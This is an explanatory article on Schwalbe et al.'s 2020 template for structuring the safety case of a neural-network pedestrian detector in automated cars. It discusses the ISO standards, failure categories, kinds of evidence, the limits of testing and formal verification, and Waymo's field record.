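# "Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception in Automotive Applications" (Schwalbe et al., 2020)

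## The paper, the project behind it and the standards it started from

In *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception in Automotive Applications* (2020), Schwalbe, Knie, Sämann and colleagues proposed a way to argue that a neural network that detects pedestrians for an automated car is safe enough to use. They named the ways such networks fail and turned each into a safety requirement. To support these requirements, they called for several kinds of evidence, from how engineers build the network to the checks that run beside it in the car. They provided a template with examples, but ran no experiment and did not fill in the template for a real system.

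A deep neural network (DNN) is a program with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on examples sets the weights, whereas a programmer writes the rules of ordinary software by hand. Car makers want to use DNNs for perception, the part of an automated car that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as where pedestrians are. Nobody can write rules that identify every pedestrian in every posture, coat and light, but a network can learn to detect pedestrians from labelled images. The lack of written rules is a problem for safety engineers, whose methods were developed for software that people specify before writing.

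### Publication and authorship

The paper is on pages 383 to 394 of Springer's proceedings of the SAFECOMP 2020 workshops. SAFECOMP is a conference on the safety, reliability and security of computer systems, and its four workshops that year all took place on 15 September. The computer science bibliography dblp, in *39th SAFECOMP Workshops 2020* (2020), lists the paper under WAISE, the Third International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering. The organisers had planned to meet in Lisbon but moved everything online because of COVID-19. In *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*, the volume's editors, Casimiro, Ortmeier and colleagues (2020), report that each paper needed at least three independent reviewers and that the workshops accepted 30 of 45 regular papers. The organisers also invited work in progress and potentially controversial topics, which suits a paper that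 offers a template without results.

Six of the seven authors worked in the car industry. Gesina Schwalbe was at the supplier Continental, Timo Sämann at the supplier Valeo, Timo Dobberphul at Volkswagen, and Lydia Gauerhof and Shervin Raafatnia at two Bosch sites. Bernhard Knie listed both the firm Automotive Safety Technologies and the University of Rome Tor Vergata, and Vittorio Rocco listed only the university.

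Schwalbe (2022) reprints the paper in full in a doctoral thesis at the University of Bamberg, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, and explains who contributed what. Schwalbe contributed more than half of the content, mainly the account of how DNNs fail and the argument structure that follows from it, and also drew up the outline and figures. The co-authors wrote the passages on evidence from the development process, safety mechanisms in the component and the system, and validation, but Schwalbe does not say who wrote which passage.

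Much of the material had existed in earlier forms. Schwalbe and Schels (2019), in *Strategies for Safety Goal Decomposition for Neural Networks*, had sketched an argument based on representative test cases, robustness, the network's inner representation and logic, and the detection of failures. Sämann and two other colleagues had listed weaknesses of DNNs. Raafatnia had helped compile a list of "safety concerns", which appeared as a separate paper at the same workshop.

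### A safety case for a car that brakes for pedestrians

The running example is an emergency braking function. A DNN locates pedestrians, and a downstream control function decides whether to brake. If the DNN misses a pedestrian (a false negative), the car may hit that person. If it reports a pedestrian who is not there (a false positive, or ghost detection), the car brakes unnecessarily and the vehicle behind may run into it. Lowering the threshold for reporting a pedestrian reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so an argument that addresses only one kind of error proves little.

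Before such a car goes on the road, its manufacturer has to show that it is safe, often with a safety case. Schwalbe, following Bishop and Bloomfield, defines this as a convincing and valid argument, backed by a documented body of evidence, that a system is adequately safe for a given application and environment. "Safe" here means free of unreasonable risk, not of all risk. Because the argument is made for a given environment, a safety case for city streets would not carry over to a motorway. The reasoning can be a proof, but it can also be probabilistic or rest on qualitative judgement.

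Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in goal structuring notation (GSN). Goals are claims, strategies explain how a goal splits into smaller ones, and evidence sits at the ends of the branches. For the braking function, a small tree might look like this:

- Goal: the emergency braking function is acceptably safe on city streets
  - Strategy: argue over each hazard
    - Goal: the car brakes in time for a pedestrian in its path
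      - Goal: the DNN overlooks pedestrians no more often than an agreed rate
        - Evidence: results on test images that contain pedestrians
      - Goal: the brakes respond correctly to the command
        - Evidence: brake tests
    - Goal: the car does not brake without cause
      - Goal: the DNN reports absent pedestrians no more often than an agreed rate
        - Evidence: results on recorded drives through streets without pedestrians

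GSN also has boxes for context (which streets, which speeds), assumptions (the car never leaves the city) and justifications. It includes these because each connecting line in the tree is itself a claim that somebody can dispute. The test results under the first DNN goal may be accurate and still fail to support it, for instance if all the images were taken on sunny days.

The paper is about what belongs beneath the two DNN goals. A single batch of test results would persuade few assessors that those goals are met, so Schwalbe et al. split the claim about the network further, according to the ways in which DNNs fail. Their diagram begins at that level, with three goals about the network and none above them about the car. In January 2020, however, Schwalbe and Martin Schels had published a tree whose top goal was that a system based on a neural network is acceptably safe to operate. Anyone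 who uses the later template has to supply the upper part of the argument, including the step from a road hazard to a DNN error.

### What ISO 26262 and SOTIF covered

Schwalbe et al. started from two documents of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first, ISO 26262, was published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It is the car industry's standard on functional safety and covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Engineers who follow it identify a system's hazards and rate each by how probable harm is, how severe it would be and how well the driver or others could still avert it. The rating assigns the hazard to one of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels. Higher levels call for more measures, applied more carefully, in design, testing and operation. The first edition (ISO, 2011) excluded nominal performance, which is how well a system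 does its job when it has not malfunctioned.

That exclusion matters for a DNN because a DNN can fail without any hardware fault or programming error. For example, it might miss a pedestrian in the rain because few of its training images showed rain, so the car would not brake.

In January 2019, ISO issued a separate document for such hazards, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, known as SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, from the limits of sensors and algorithms or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway, the same kind of error as the ghost pedestrian. The 2019 text was a Publicly Available Specification, in effect a draft of the later standard, and ISO withdrew it on 30 June 2022. ISO had written it chiefly for emergency systems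 and for driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where a human driver remains responsible, and cautioned that higher levels might need additional measures. The paper, by contrast, is about perception for high and full automation.

Schwalbe and colleagues held that neither document dealt properly with failures specific to DNNs. In their review of the standards, they wrote that SOTIF did not yet consider the limitations of DNNs in detail. This is fair, since ISO mentions functions that use machine learning in the document's introduction and gives two of its 54 numbered pages to an informative (non-binding) annex on off-line training. In their own introduction, they went further and wrote of hazardous failures "not covered by existing safety standards". That seems too strong, since a missed pedestrian is just the kind of performance limitation for which ISO wrote the SOTIF document.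 But the document gave an engineer in 2020 little help on which properties of a DNN to examine, and how.

The problem with the older standard, ISO 26262, is clearest in code inspection, one of the methods it lists for verifying software. A reviewer reads the program and checks it against its requirements. This works well for a hand-written braking rule, because the reviewer can find the line that compares the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance, check the comparison, and ask for a correction to that line alone. The code of a DNN is largely generic arithmetic, and much the same code could run a network that looks for tumours in X-rays. The network detects pedestrians because of its weights, often millions of them, and training spreads a concept such as "head" or "leg" over many weights at once. So a reviewer can approve every line of code without learning how the network behaves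 in rain. To fix an error, developers have to retrain the network, which can spoil detections that worked before.

Schwalbe et al. cited an analysis of ISO 26262 by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki and concluded that few of the methods in the standard apply to DNNs. Two years later, in the thesis, Schwalbe wrote that many of them still apply, especially to the implementation, but lose their effect when used to assess the trained model. This milder judgment fits code inspection better, because a reviewer can still catch ordinary programming errors in the code.

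Newer documents did address automated driving or neural networks directly. Schwalbe et al. looked at the industry white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving*, the American standard UL 4600, a German guideline for image recognition and a report from the European aviation regulator. In their view, these documents took a bottom-up approach, collecting good practice and forms of evidence. They wanted to add a top-down approach, which first identifies what can go wrong with a DNN and only then what evidence is needed to address it.

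### KI Absicherung

The paper came out of KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance"), a German research project that ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. Volkswagen led it, with Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute near Bonn, as deputy leader and scientific coordinator. The budget was 41 million euros, of which the federal economics ministry paid 19.2 million. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Absicherung* (2020), a press release from May of that year, the partners wanted to build a rigorous and provable chain of argument for approving AI functions in highly automated cars, and to get the industry to agree on it in dialogue with standards bodies and certifiers. The project also had commercial aims from the start, as part of a government strategy to secure the German car industry's lead in automated driving.

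Pedestrian detection was the use case for the whole project. Fraunhofer IKS, which took part, lists five subprojects on its page *AI assurance*. One developed detection algorithms, another generated synthetic street scenes, including rare ones, for training and testing, and a third assembled methods and measures for judging the networks. The fourth, "Assurance strategy", had to establish whether and under what conditions an AI function can meet its safety requirements, and to disclose the remaining risks where it cannot. The fifth handled project management and the exchange with standards bodies. The paper's subject is closest to the assurance strategy.

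Published figures for the number of partners range from 24 to 28, partly because membership changed. The press release of May 2020 lists 25 partners, while Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, which announced the closing event in June 2022, lists 24. The later list omits Hella Aglaia, Visteon and AID and adds Elektronische Fahrwerksysteme and Fraunhofer IKS. The highest figure also includes external partners. *KI Absicherung*, the researcher Bär's own page about the project, gives 24 partners plus 4 external ones, which matches the total of 28 given by Fraunhofer IKS. The external partners were three technology firms and the company that managed the project. The five companies behind the paper (Continental, Valeo, Volkswagen, Bosch and Automotive Safety Technologies) appear on both lists, but Tor Vergata appears on neither.

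The workshop took place in the fifteenth month of the 36-month project, so the paper is an early output. It leaves for further research refining the argument on the pedestrian use case, filling gaps where no suitable method existed, and determining how much each method reduces the overall risk. The project presented its finished approach in Berlin on 23 June 2022.

### The limits the authors set

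The paper covers a narrow part of this undertaking. Schwalbe and colleagues excluded hardware and software implementation failures, which ISO 26262 normally addresses, and SOTIF matters that are not specific to DNNs. They also postponed questions of system architecture such as redundancy, where a second sensor or algorithm compensates for failures of the first.

The paper also leaves out timing. Its model of the braking function is loosely based on the work of Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer who analyses accidents as failures of control in a whole system and not only as breakdowns of single parts. On that view, a detection can cause harm by being late or early as well as by being wrong. The paper names all three faults but addresses only wrong detections. It also sets aside running time and memory use, which depend on the hardware. Lateness matters because a car at 50 km/h covers about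 seven metres in half a second, and hardware is not always the cause. A network that recognises a pedestrian only once the figure has grown large in the image is late because of what it has learned. An assessment of single images would record this as several misses followed by a success.

The paper leaves out redundancy, so it gives no value for the "agreed rate" in the DNN goals of the small tree above. A car that also has radar can tolerate more misses from its camera network than a car that relies on the camera alone, so the permissible rate depends on the rest of the system.

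## From the weaknesses of neural networks to safety requirements

The top-down part of the argument begins with the weaknesses of trained networks, which Schwalbe and colleagues call DNN insufficiencies. They took the term from *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), where HAD stands for highly automated driving.

A DNN insufficiency is a property of a trained DNN that is inherent to the technology and harms its use in safety-critical systems. Poor detection in rain due to a lack of rainy training images is an example, because only a system that learns from examples can fail this way. A bug in the code that resizes the camera image is not a DNN insufficiency, even if it makes the car miss a pedestrian, because any software can contain bugs. Sämann and colleagues call causes such as missing rainy images "acquired" reasons,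 which lie in choices about data, network design and training. They also describe "inherited" reasons, which lie in the principles of current AI and which they accepted as given.

### The black box and the failures that cause accidents

A neural network is a black box that cannot be checked by inspecting its code, because it forms its own features during training, and these need not resemble anything a person would use to recognise a pedestrian. This does not cause accidents by itself, since a network with unreadable features might still find every pedestrian, but it weakens the safety argument because a tester cannot tell which images are likely to expose a fault. An assessor who sees two street scenes as nearly identical will also expect the same result on both, but the network may produce different results.

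*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt et al., 2020) had already separated problems that lead directly to faulty behaviour from black-box traits that make safety hard to assess. Schwalbe et al. used the same division. In the first group they put failures of generalisation, meaning poor performance on images the network did not see in training. They distinguished three kinds of these failures.

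A network fails at simple generalisation when it handles images poorly because they differ from the training data in a few semantic attributes, which are scene features with an everyday name, such as rain. The training data may contain too few such images, or the network may have memorised its training images or learned too little from them (underfitting).

Wrong internal logic is a different kind of failure. Training reinforces any correlation that improves predictions on the training data, even a misleading one. In an example from Schwalbe et al., a network predicts pedestrians below all traffic lights and ignores pedestrians' physical features. It may have learned this because, for instance, people often wait at crossings in the training data. Such a network would detect pedestrians at empty crossings and could overlook someone who steps out between parked cars. Its errors follow a rule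 that a person could state and use to predict new errors.

The remaining kind of weakness is instability. A slight change to the input, called a perturbation, can drastically alter the output even when the input's meaning to a human stays the same. An attacker may create the perturbation by altering pixels or objects in the street. It can also come from a shifted camera, fog, dirt on the lens, faulty pixels or a transmission error.

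Schwalbe et al. measure generalisation as performance on unseen test images relative to performance on the training images, so a network can score well while performing badly on both. For example, a network that finds 70% of pedestrians in training and 69% in testing generalises almost perfectly by this measure, but it misses too many pedestrians to be used for braking. This pattern is typical of underfitting, so an assessor also needs an absolute standard. The requirement for simple generalisation provides one, at least in principle, because it includes safe performance as well as a small gap between training and test results.

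### Three goals and what lies beneath them

The authors turned each kind of generalisation failure into a goal in their GSN tree. Their diagram uses the labels G3.1 and G3.2 twice, for two sub-goals about logic and again for two about stability, so it is safer to name the goals in words:

- Goal: the DNN performs safely on an approximation of the target domain
  - Strategy: argue over all relevant attributes and combinations of attributes
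- Goal: the DNN applies the semantic logic that the approximation assumes
  - Goal: the concepts it uses are relevant to the domain and the task
    - Goal: it uses the relevant concepts that experts specified in advance
    - Goal: the concepts that analysts can extract from it are relevant
  - Goal: it applies correct logic to those concepts
    - Goal: it respects the available domain knowledge, argued rule by rule
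    - Goal: the rules that analysts can extract from it are correct
- Goal: the DNN is stable under relevant classes of perturbations
  - Goal: it is stable under adversarial attacks
  - Goal: it is stable under changes to the sensor setup
  - Goal: it is stable under realistic noise

The "approximation" in the performance goal is a selection of inputs that covers the relevant semantic aspects of the real domain. Because nobody can list every possible street image, engineers can instead list ages, degrees of occlusion and kinds of weather, and collect images for each.

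The goals for logic and stability address a weakness in all testing. A tester tries a finite number of images and assumes that the network behaves similarly on the images in between. For example, if it detects a pedestrian in one image, it should still do so when a distant traffic light changes from red to green. This assumption fails for a network that relies on traffic lights, because what the image shows has changed, and it can fail for an unstable network because a few pixels have changed. The performance goal covers the tested images, and the logic and stability goals support the assumption that the network behaves similarly on the rest.

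Within the logic goal, engineers can catch different faults by checking content specified in advance and by extracting content from the network. Experts might specify that the network should represent heads and legs, and that a head usually belongs to a person. Checking this can reveal a missing concept, but it is unlikely to reveal the traffic-light shortcut, because no expert would think to list it. An analyst who extracts the rules the network follows might find the shortcut, but may not notice what is missing.

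The logic goal conflicts somewhat with the warning about assessors' expectations. Schwalbe and colleagues wanted to keep human assumptions about the task from distorting the assessment, but this goal measures a network against human concepts. A detector could in principle be reliable while using features that no expert would choose, and it would then fail the sub-goal on specified concepts without being dangerous. The goal makes more sense as a way to gain confidence about untested images than as a requirement for every safe network. Extracting concepts helps only a little, since a person still has to judge whether an unfamiliar concept is relevant.

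### Why rain needs its own argument

Schwalbe et al. ask for sufficient performance overall and also on each safety-critical subset. An invented example shows why the overall figure is not enough. A test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, nearly all of them in dry weather:

| Weather | Pedestrians | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dry | 9,800 | 98 | 1% |
| Rain | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Total | 10,000 | 158 | 1.58% |

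If the agreed limit were 2%, the network would pass even though it misses almost one in three pedestrians in rain. If retraining reduced dry misses to 50 but raised rainy misses to 70, the overall miss rate would fall to 1.2% while the rate in rain rose to 35%.

Schwalbe et al. also mention weighting the overall result, which partly helps. If a fifth of the pedestrians in the intended city appear in rain, the weighted miss rate of the original network is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%, and it fails the test. But in a city where it seldom rains, the same network would pass again, even though it would still miss 30% of pedestrians in rain.

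Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* sketches the same effect with skin colour instead of weather. In its example, grouping the results reveals that the network does consistently worse on dark-skinned pedestrians. Other kinds of easy cases can also inflate an average. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, warn about test sets with too many large, unobstructed objects. An average can also make a network look worse than it is. Willers and colleagues point out that common metrics count a missed pedestrian 500 metres ahead of a car at 30 km/h the same as one directly in front of it, so an engineer would also want to separate results by distance.

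Arguing attribute by attribute soon becomes laborious. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, and most would have no test images. Others may have too few to show much. If 10 of the 200 pedestrians in rain are children, a network that misses a quarter of such children would still find all 10 about 6% of the time. Engineers have to decide which combinations are relevant enough to need their own data, and the template has no rule for deciding this.

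### The definitions of 2022

In the 2020 paper, the kinds of failure are distinguished mainly through examples. Schwalbe's 2022 thesis defines them by the data that trigger a failure. An error is an output that is too far, by a chosen measure of distance, from what humans have marked as correct. For a pedestrian detector, the measure might be based on the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, with a detection counting as a miss if the overlap is below a threshold.

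The thesis then compares two distributions of input images. The *reference distribution* describes images on which the network should perform well. The user chooses it, and the default is the distribution of the training data. An *associated distribution* triggers a particular insufficiency. Performance on a test set drawn from it must be considerably worse than the reference performance, and the insufficiency must cause the errors responsible for the drop. In the invented example, the reference distribution could be dry scenes, with a miss rate of 1%, and the associated distribution could be rainy scenes, with a miss rate of 30%.

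Schwalbe then sorts insufficiencies by how the two distributions differ:

- In a simple failure, they differ in a few semantic dimensions, such as day and night, without any complicated rule. Cases where the network already does badly on the reference distribution belong here too, which takes care of underfitting.
- In a logical failure, symbolic rules describe the triggering cases, for example "a person of whom only the head is visible".
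- In a robustness failure, the difference lies in non-semantic features such as the level of noise.

This way of sorting failures is practical because testers don't have to trace an error to its origin in training. Schwalbe notes that this is usually impossible, since the result also depends on factors such as the initial weights and the order of the training images. Testers can instead look for groups of images on which the network fails unusually often. If small pedestrians form such a group, the insufficiency is associated with small pedestrians.

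The second condition still makes the definition nearly circular. It requires that the insufficiency caused the errors, but in practice the tester identifies the insufficiency by the images on which the errors occur. A tester can check the drop in performance, but the cause remains a hypothesis until someone varies only the suspected feature. The thesis also gives no numerical threshold for "considerably".

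### Fog, a visible head and graffiti

Some ordinary cases are hard to assign to a single category. Weather is an attribute in the performance goal, but Schwalbe et al. list fog as a source of noise under instability. The thesis likewise uses rain both as an example of a simple failure and as a kind of realistic noise. Other authors also disagree about weather. Sämann and colleagues treat changed weather as a problem of generalisation and raindrops on the sensor as a problem of robustness, whereas Willers and colleagues count certain weather conditions among the perturbations that networks are sensitive to.

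The categories can overlap because they are defined by different criteria. An attribute is semantic if ordinary language has a name for it, and a change is a perturbation if it is slight and leaves the meaning intact for a human. Light fog meets both criteria, since everyone can name it and a driver can still see the pedestrian through it. Dense fog that hides the pedestrian meets only the semantic criterion.

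Whether fog is classed as an attribute or a perturbation affects how an engineer tests for it. If it is an attribute, the engineer would naturally collect foggy scenes and report the miss rate on them. If it is a perturbation, the engineer can take a clear image that the network handles correctly and add fog in small steps until the detection disappears. Either method can expose a fault that the other misses, so there is a good case for putting fog under both goals. This duplication is better than having the teams in charge of attributes and noise each assume that the other has dealt with fog.

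The thesis's example of a logical failure is a network that misses a person hidden behind a parked car except for the head, because it has not learned that a head implies a person. But occlusion is also on the paper's list of attributes, so a tester might first notice a high miss rate for heavily hidden pedestrians and classify it as a simple failure. To separate the two explanations, the tester could compare pedestrians with equally large parts of the body hidden, some with only the head showing and others with only the legs. If the network misses both groups, it probably handles occlusion poorly in general. If it detects the pedestrians whose legs are showing but misses those whose heads are showing, it more likely hasn't learned the link between head and person. The case illustrates Schwalbe's concession in the thesis that some simple failures may be closely related to logical ones.

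Graffiti on a road sign raises the problem of naming again. The thesis classifies it under non-semantic robustness, alongside artificial noise patterns, although graffiti is visible in the scene and has an ordinary name. This classification works only if "non-semantic" means that the sign's meaning to a driver is unchanged. Which stability sub-goal applies depends on intent. Ordinary graffiti would be realistic noise, but a sticker designed to fool the network is an attack, even if the two look alike to a passer-by. The distinction affects the evidence needed, because engineers can estimate how often graffiti occurs and test typical examples, whereas an attacker will search for a pattern that fools the network.

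### What the categories owe to earlier work

The goal tree developed from one in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020), published that January. The earlier tree had goals for safe performance on a representative test set, correct concepts and relations, and robustness. It also split given rules from extracted ones, but only for the network's reasoning. The later tree applies this split to concepts as well, replaces the representative test set with an argument over attributes, and has separate robustness goals for attacks, sensor changes and noise. Failure detection, one of the four aspects in Schwalbe and Schels's 2019 sketch, is no longer among the goals and appears in the discussion of evidence instead.

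From Sämann's group came the idea of organising the argument around insufficiencies, but not the exact list. Sämann and colleagues had five: lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. Schwalbe et al. left out efficiency, which covers running time and memory use. They have no category for plausibility, under which Sämann's group had placed pedestrians in physically impossible positions and false predictions made with high confidence. An impossible position could count as faulty logic, but excessive confidence has no goal of its own in the new tree. The sources also sort several common problems differently:

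| Problem | Sämann and colleagues | Willers and colleagues | Schwalbe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable features | Lack of explainability | Incomprehensible behaviour | Black-box property |
| Changed camera position | Lack of generalisation | Data do not match the real world | Instability |
| Adversarial attack | Lack of robustness | Brittleness | Instability |
| Excessive confidence | Lack of plausibility | Unreliable confidence information | No separate category |

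Willers and colleagues list nine "safety concerns", which usually precede insufficiencies. They define concerns as underlying issues that may harm the safety of a system. In the chain of events they describe, a concern can lead to an insufficiency, which stays latent until a triggering event turns it into an error. In the case of rain, the concern is that the training data do not represent the real world, and the insufficiency is the network's poor detection in wet weather. A rainy evening is the triggering event, and the missed pedestrian is the error.

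Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original list, later defined a concern more narrowly as the source of a functional insufficiency. They prefer to start with sources because the same wrong output can have different triggers that need different remedies. The distinction between a source and an insufficiency is not always clear. Brittleness, for example, is on both lists of concerns, but as a property of the trained network it fits the definition of an insufficiency just as well.

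Other concerns have no counterpart among the insufficiencies. Willers and colleagues, for example, list inadequate separation of training and test data. If neighbouring frames of one video end up in both sets, the test result will be too good. Because the fault is in the testing, not the network, Schwalbe et al. have no goal for it and deal with it through rules for dividing the data, as part of the evidence.

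## Three kinds of evidence, and why testing alone is not enough

Rules for dividing the data belong to the bottom-up half of the proposal, in which Schwalbe et al. sorted the evidence that could support their three goals. They saw their scheme as a refinement of *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, where Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) had identified six types of evidence. The new scheme has two branches:

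- Prevention and mitigation
  - Measures during creation: network design, data collection, training
  - Mechanisms at run time: at the input, inside the DNN, at its output
- Detection and measurement
  - Verification: does the network meet its stated requirements?
  - Validation: are those requirements the right ones, and complete?

Since verification and validation (V&V) are hard to separate in practice, this amounts to three families of evidence.

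### Evidence from how engineers build the network

The first kind of evidence comes from applying ordinary software engineering to a DNN. Developers set requirements for each intermediate product (the untrained network, the labelled datasets and the trained network) and check that the product meets them. In the design phase, for example, they can require the network to report a confidence with each detection. In the training phase, they can require this confidence to be calibrated, meaning that detections with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time.

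Data collection needs a specification of which scenes the dataset must contain and a guideline for labelling them. The guideline might settle whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. If two groups of labellers decide differently, the network learns from contradictory examples, and some correct detections count as errors in testing.

All of this evidence is indirect, because a network can be developed carefully and still fail to detect people. The evidence can also become outdated, because developers often compress a trained network or store its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on the car's hardware. Schwalbe et al. pointed out that somebody then has to show that the earlier safety arguments still hold.

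### Mechanisms that work while the car is driving

Run-time mechanisms reduce the safety load on the DNN, which is how much the system's safety depends on the DNN working correctly. At the input, an out-of-distribution detector flags images very different from the training data, such as a snow-covered street if all the training images came from summer. Inside the DNN, developers can measure the uncertainty of its result. At the output, a plausibility check can catch probable errors, such as a detected pedestrian who disappears from one frame to the next with nothing blocking the view.

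Schwalbe et al. suggested that the car respond to high uncertainty by dropping the output, switching to another predictor or slowing down gently. Dropping the output seems a poor choice for emergency braking, since the car would ignore a detection that might be correct. Slowing down is safer, provided alarms are rare enough for the car to remain usable.

A system can also combine the output with signals from other sensors, which have different weaknesses. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi operator Waymo calls several kinds of sensor indispensable and says that cameras alone are not enough.

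A monitor needs evidence of its own. Suppose a DNN misses 1 in 100 pedestrians and a monitor detects nine out of ten of those misses. Then 1 in 1,000 pedestrians goes unnoticed by both. But if developers tuned the monitor on the same sunny images as the DNN, both may fail in fog, and more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians would then go unnoticed. Attackers are another problem. Schwalbe et al. cite a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner for the detection of adversarial examples, but that paper showed how to bypass ten such detectors.

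### The case against relying on V&V

V&V includes testing, inspection and formal verification, in which a program tries to prove mathematically that a network has a stated property. Schwalbe et al. concluded that V&V alone could not give sufficient confidence in safety. Their reasons are spread over several pages and can be put together like this:

1. Nobody can fully specify the open world in which the car drives.
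2. A test result holds only within some distance of the tested input, and testers do not know that distance.
3. Testers cannot list the features a DNN relies on, so they cannot make sure that the tests cover them.
4. Formal provers handle only certain kinds of network, work slowly on large ones, and need requirements that engineers can seldom write down.
5. Best practice in development cannot make up for these gaps, because the industry lacks field experience with DNNs in automated driving.
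6. **Thus:** a safety case should draw on all the families of evidence.

The first four premises concern V&V, and the fifth concerns measures during creation. No premise rules out relying on run-time mechanisms alone, but the need to test the monitors does. The argument also shows only that each family is insufficient by itself, not that the three together are sufficient.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because much of the appeal of machine learning, as Burton and colleagues noted, is that it doesn't need a precise specification. The world also changes. For example, a list of road users from 2010 would not have included rented electric scooters.

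Schwalbe et al. argued that test data should cover both the semantic features of scenes, such as weather and occlusion, and the internal states of the network, such as which neurons respond together. Semantic coverage alone would miss any feature the network uses that nobody has thought of. But covering every internal state is impossible. Even 1,000 neurons that were each either on or off would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, and nobody knows which of them real street scenes can produce.

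### How much does a passed test prove?

As an invented example, suppose a manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that a network misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 30,000 tests, so the manufacturer needs about 30,000 detections in a row. If one miss occurs, the manufacturer needs about 47,000 tests in total.

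A camera that takes 30 images a second records 30,000 images in under 17 minutes, but the images are not independent tests. If the recording shows 100 pedestrians for ten seconds each, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the network tends to get them all right or all wrong. In the worst case the recording counts as only 100 tests, and getting every image right shows only that the miss rate is below about 3%. The calculation also applies only to the mix of scenes in the sample. To make the same claim for rain, the manufacturer would need 30,000 pedestrians in rain, and it would have to start the count again after retraining the network.

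Whether two images count as separate tests depends on what Schwalbe et al. call the validity range, which covers how far the nearest input with significantly different behaviour is from the tested one, and how stable that input is. They mention the L2 distance as a possible measure, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the images' colour values. It is mathematically convenient but matches human judgement badly. In an image with a million colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, brightening every value by 10 produces an image at a distance of 10,000 from the original. Painting over a distant pedestrian of 50 by 20 pixels, which changes 3,000 colour values by 100 each, produces one at a distance of only about 5,500. A validity range wide enough to include the brighter image would therefore also include the one without the pedestrian.

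### What formal verification can do now

A formal proof would avoid the gaps between tests because it covers every input in a defined region. In 2020, provers could not easily handle networks of practical size. They have since improved, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

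In this competition, each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or find a counterexample. The largest image classifier among the benchmarks has 138 million parameters, and its properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. The tools may not be able to prove all of these. Newer image networks, such as vision transformers, remain difficult. The organisers use vision transformers with only two or three layers, which classify about 60% of small test images correctly, and allow each pixel value to change by one step out of 255.

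Detectors are even harder to verify because they have to locate objects as well as name them. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors robust against attacks, describes a proposed tool for single-object detectors that calculates how poorly the predicted box could overlap with the true one under any permitted change to the image. According to the paper, formal verification does not yet work for large detection models and datasets.

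So the fourth premise's point about size is weaker than in 2020 but still holds for a realistic pedestrian detector. Its point about requirements has changed less. Engineers can write "no pixel value changes by more than 1/255" as a formula, but they have no formula for "the image contains a pedestrian". One competition benchmark avoids this problem by placing an image generator in front of the network. The generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, and the tool has to prove that the network's estimate stays close to that distance, so the requirement is in metres instead of pixels. Such a proof covers only the pictures the generator can draw, and somebody still has to show that these resemble real streets.

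Another, smaller problem is that many provers assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Ladner and colleagues explain that a case very close to the boundary of a property can fall on either side, depending on how the network runs. Engineers therefore have another reason to repeat the analysis after adapting a network to the car's chip.

### What Waymo's miles say about a retrained network

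The fifth premise is now the most dated. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million Waymo miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

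There is now some field experience with DNNs in automated driving. But Waymo's record covers a whole system, with several kinds of sensor and remote staff who can help a car in difficulty, so we can infer little from it about how often the camera network alone misses a pedestrian. Another manufacturer with different sensors and a different network could not use Waymo's miles as evidence in its own safety case.

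The miles also come from many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the technology may look different today than when Waymo recorded many of those miles. Suppose a retrained version has driven a million miles without a crash. By the same reasoning as in the test example, this shows with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below about 3 per million miles. That would be better than the human figure, but it would not rule out a doubling of the rate from 1.28 to 2.56. Pedestrian injuries are much rarer than crashes, so a change in their rate would take far longer to detect.

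A good safety record can be limited to the conditions in which it was collected, as Waymo's freeway incidents show. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrections, which evidently did not cover every construction zone.

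Schwalbe et al. recommended testing each new version on earlier failures, because retraining can bring old errors back. The scenes from May would be obvious candidates. But passing those tests would not show that the problem is solved, since the results may not hold for a closure with a different layout. The fault may also be in planning, which a better detector would not fix.

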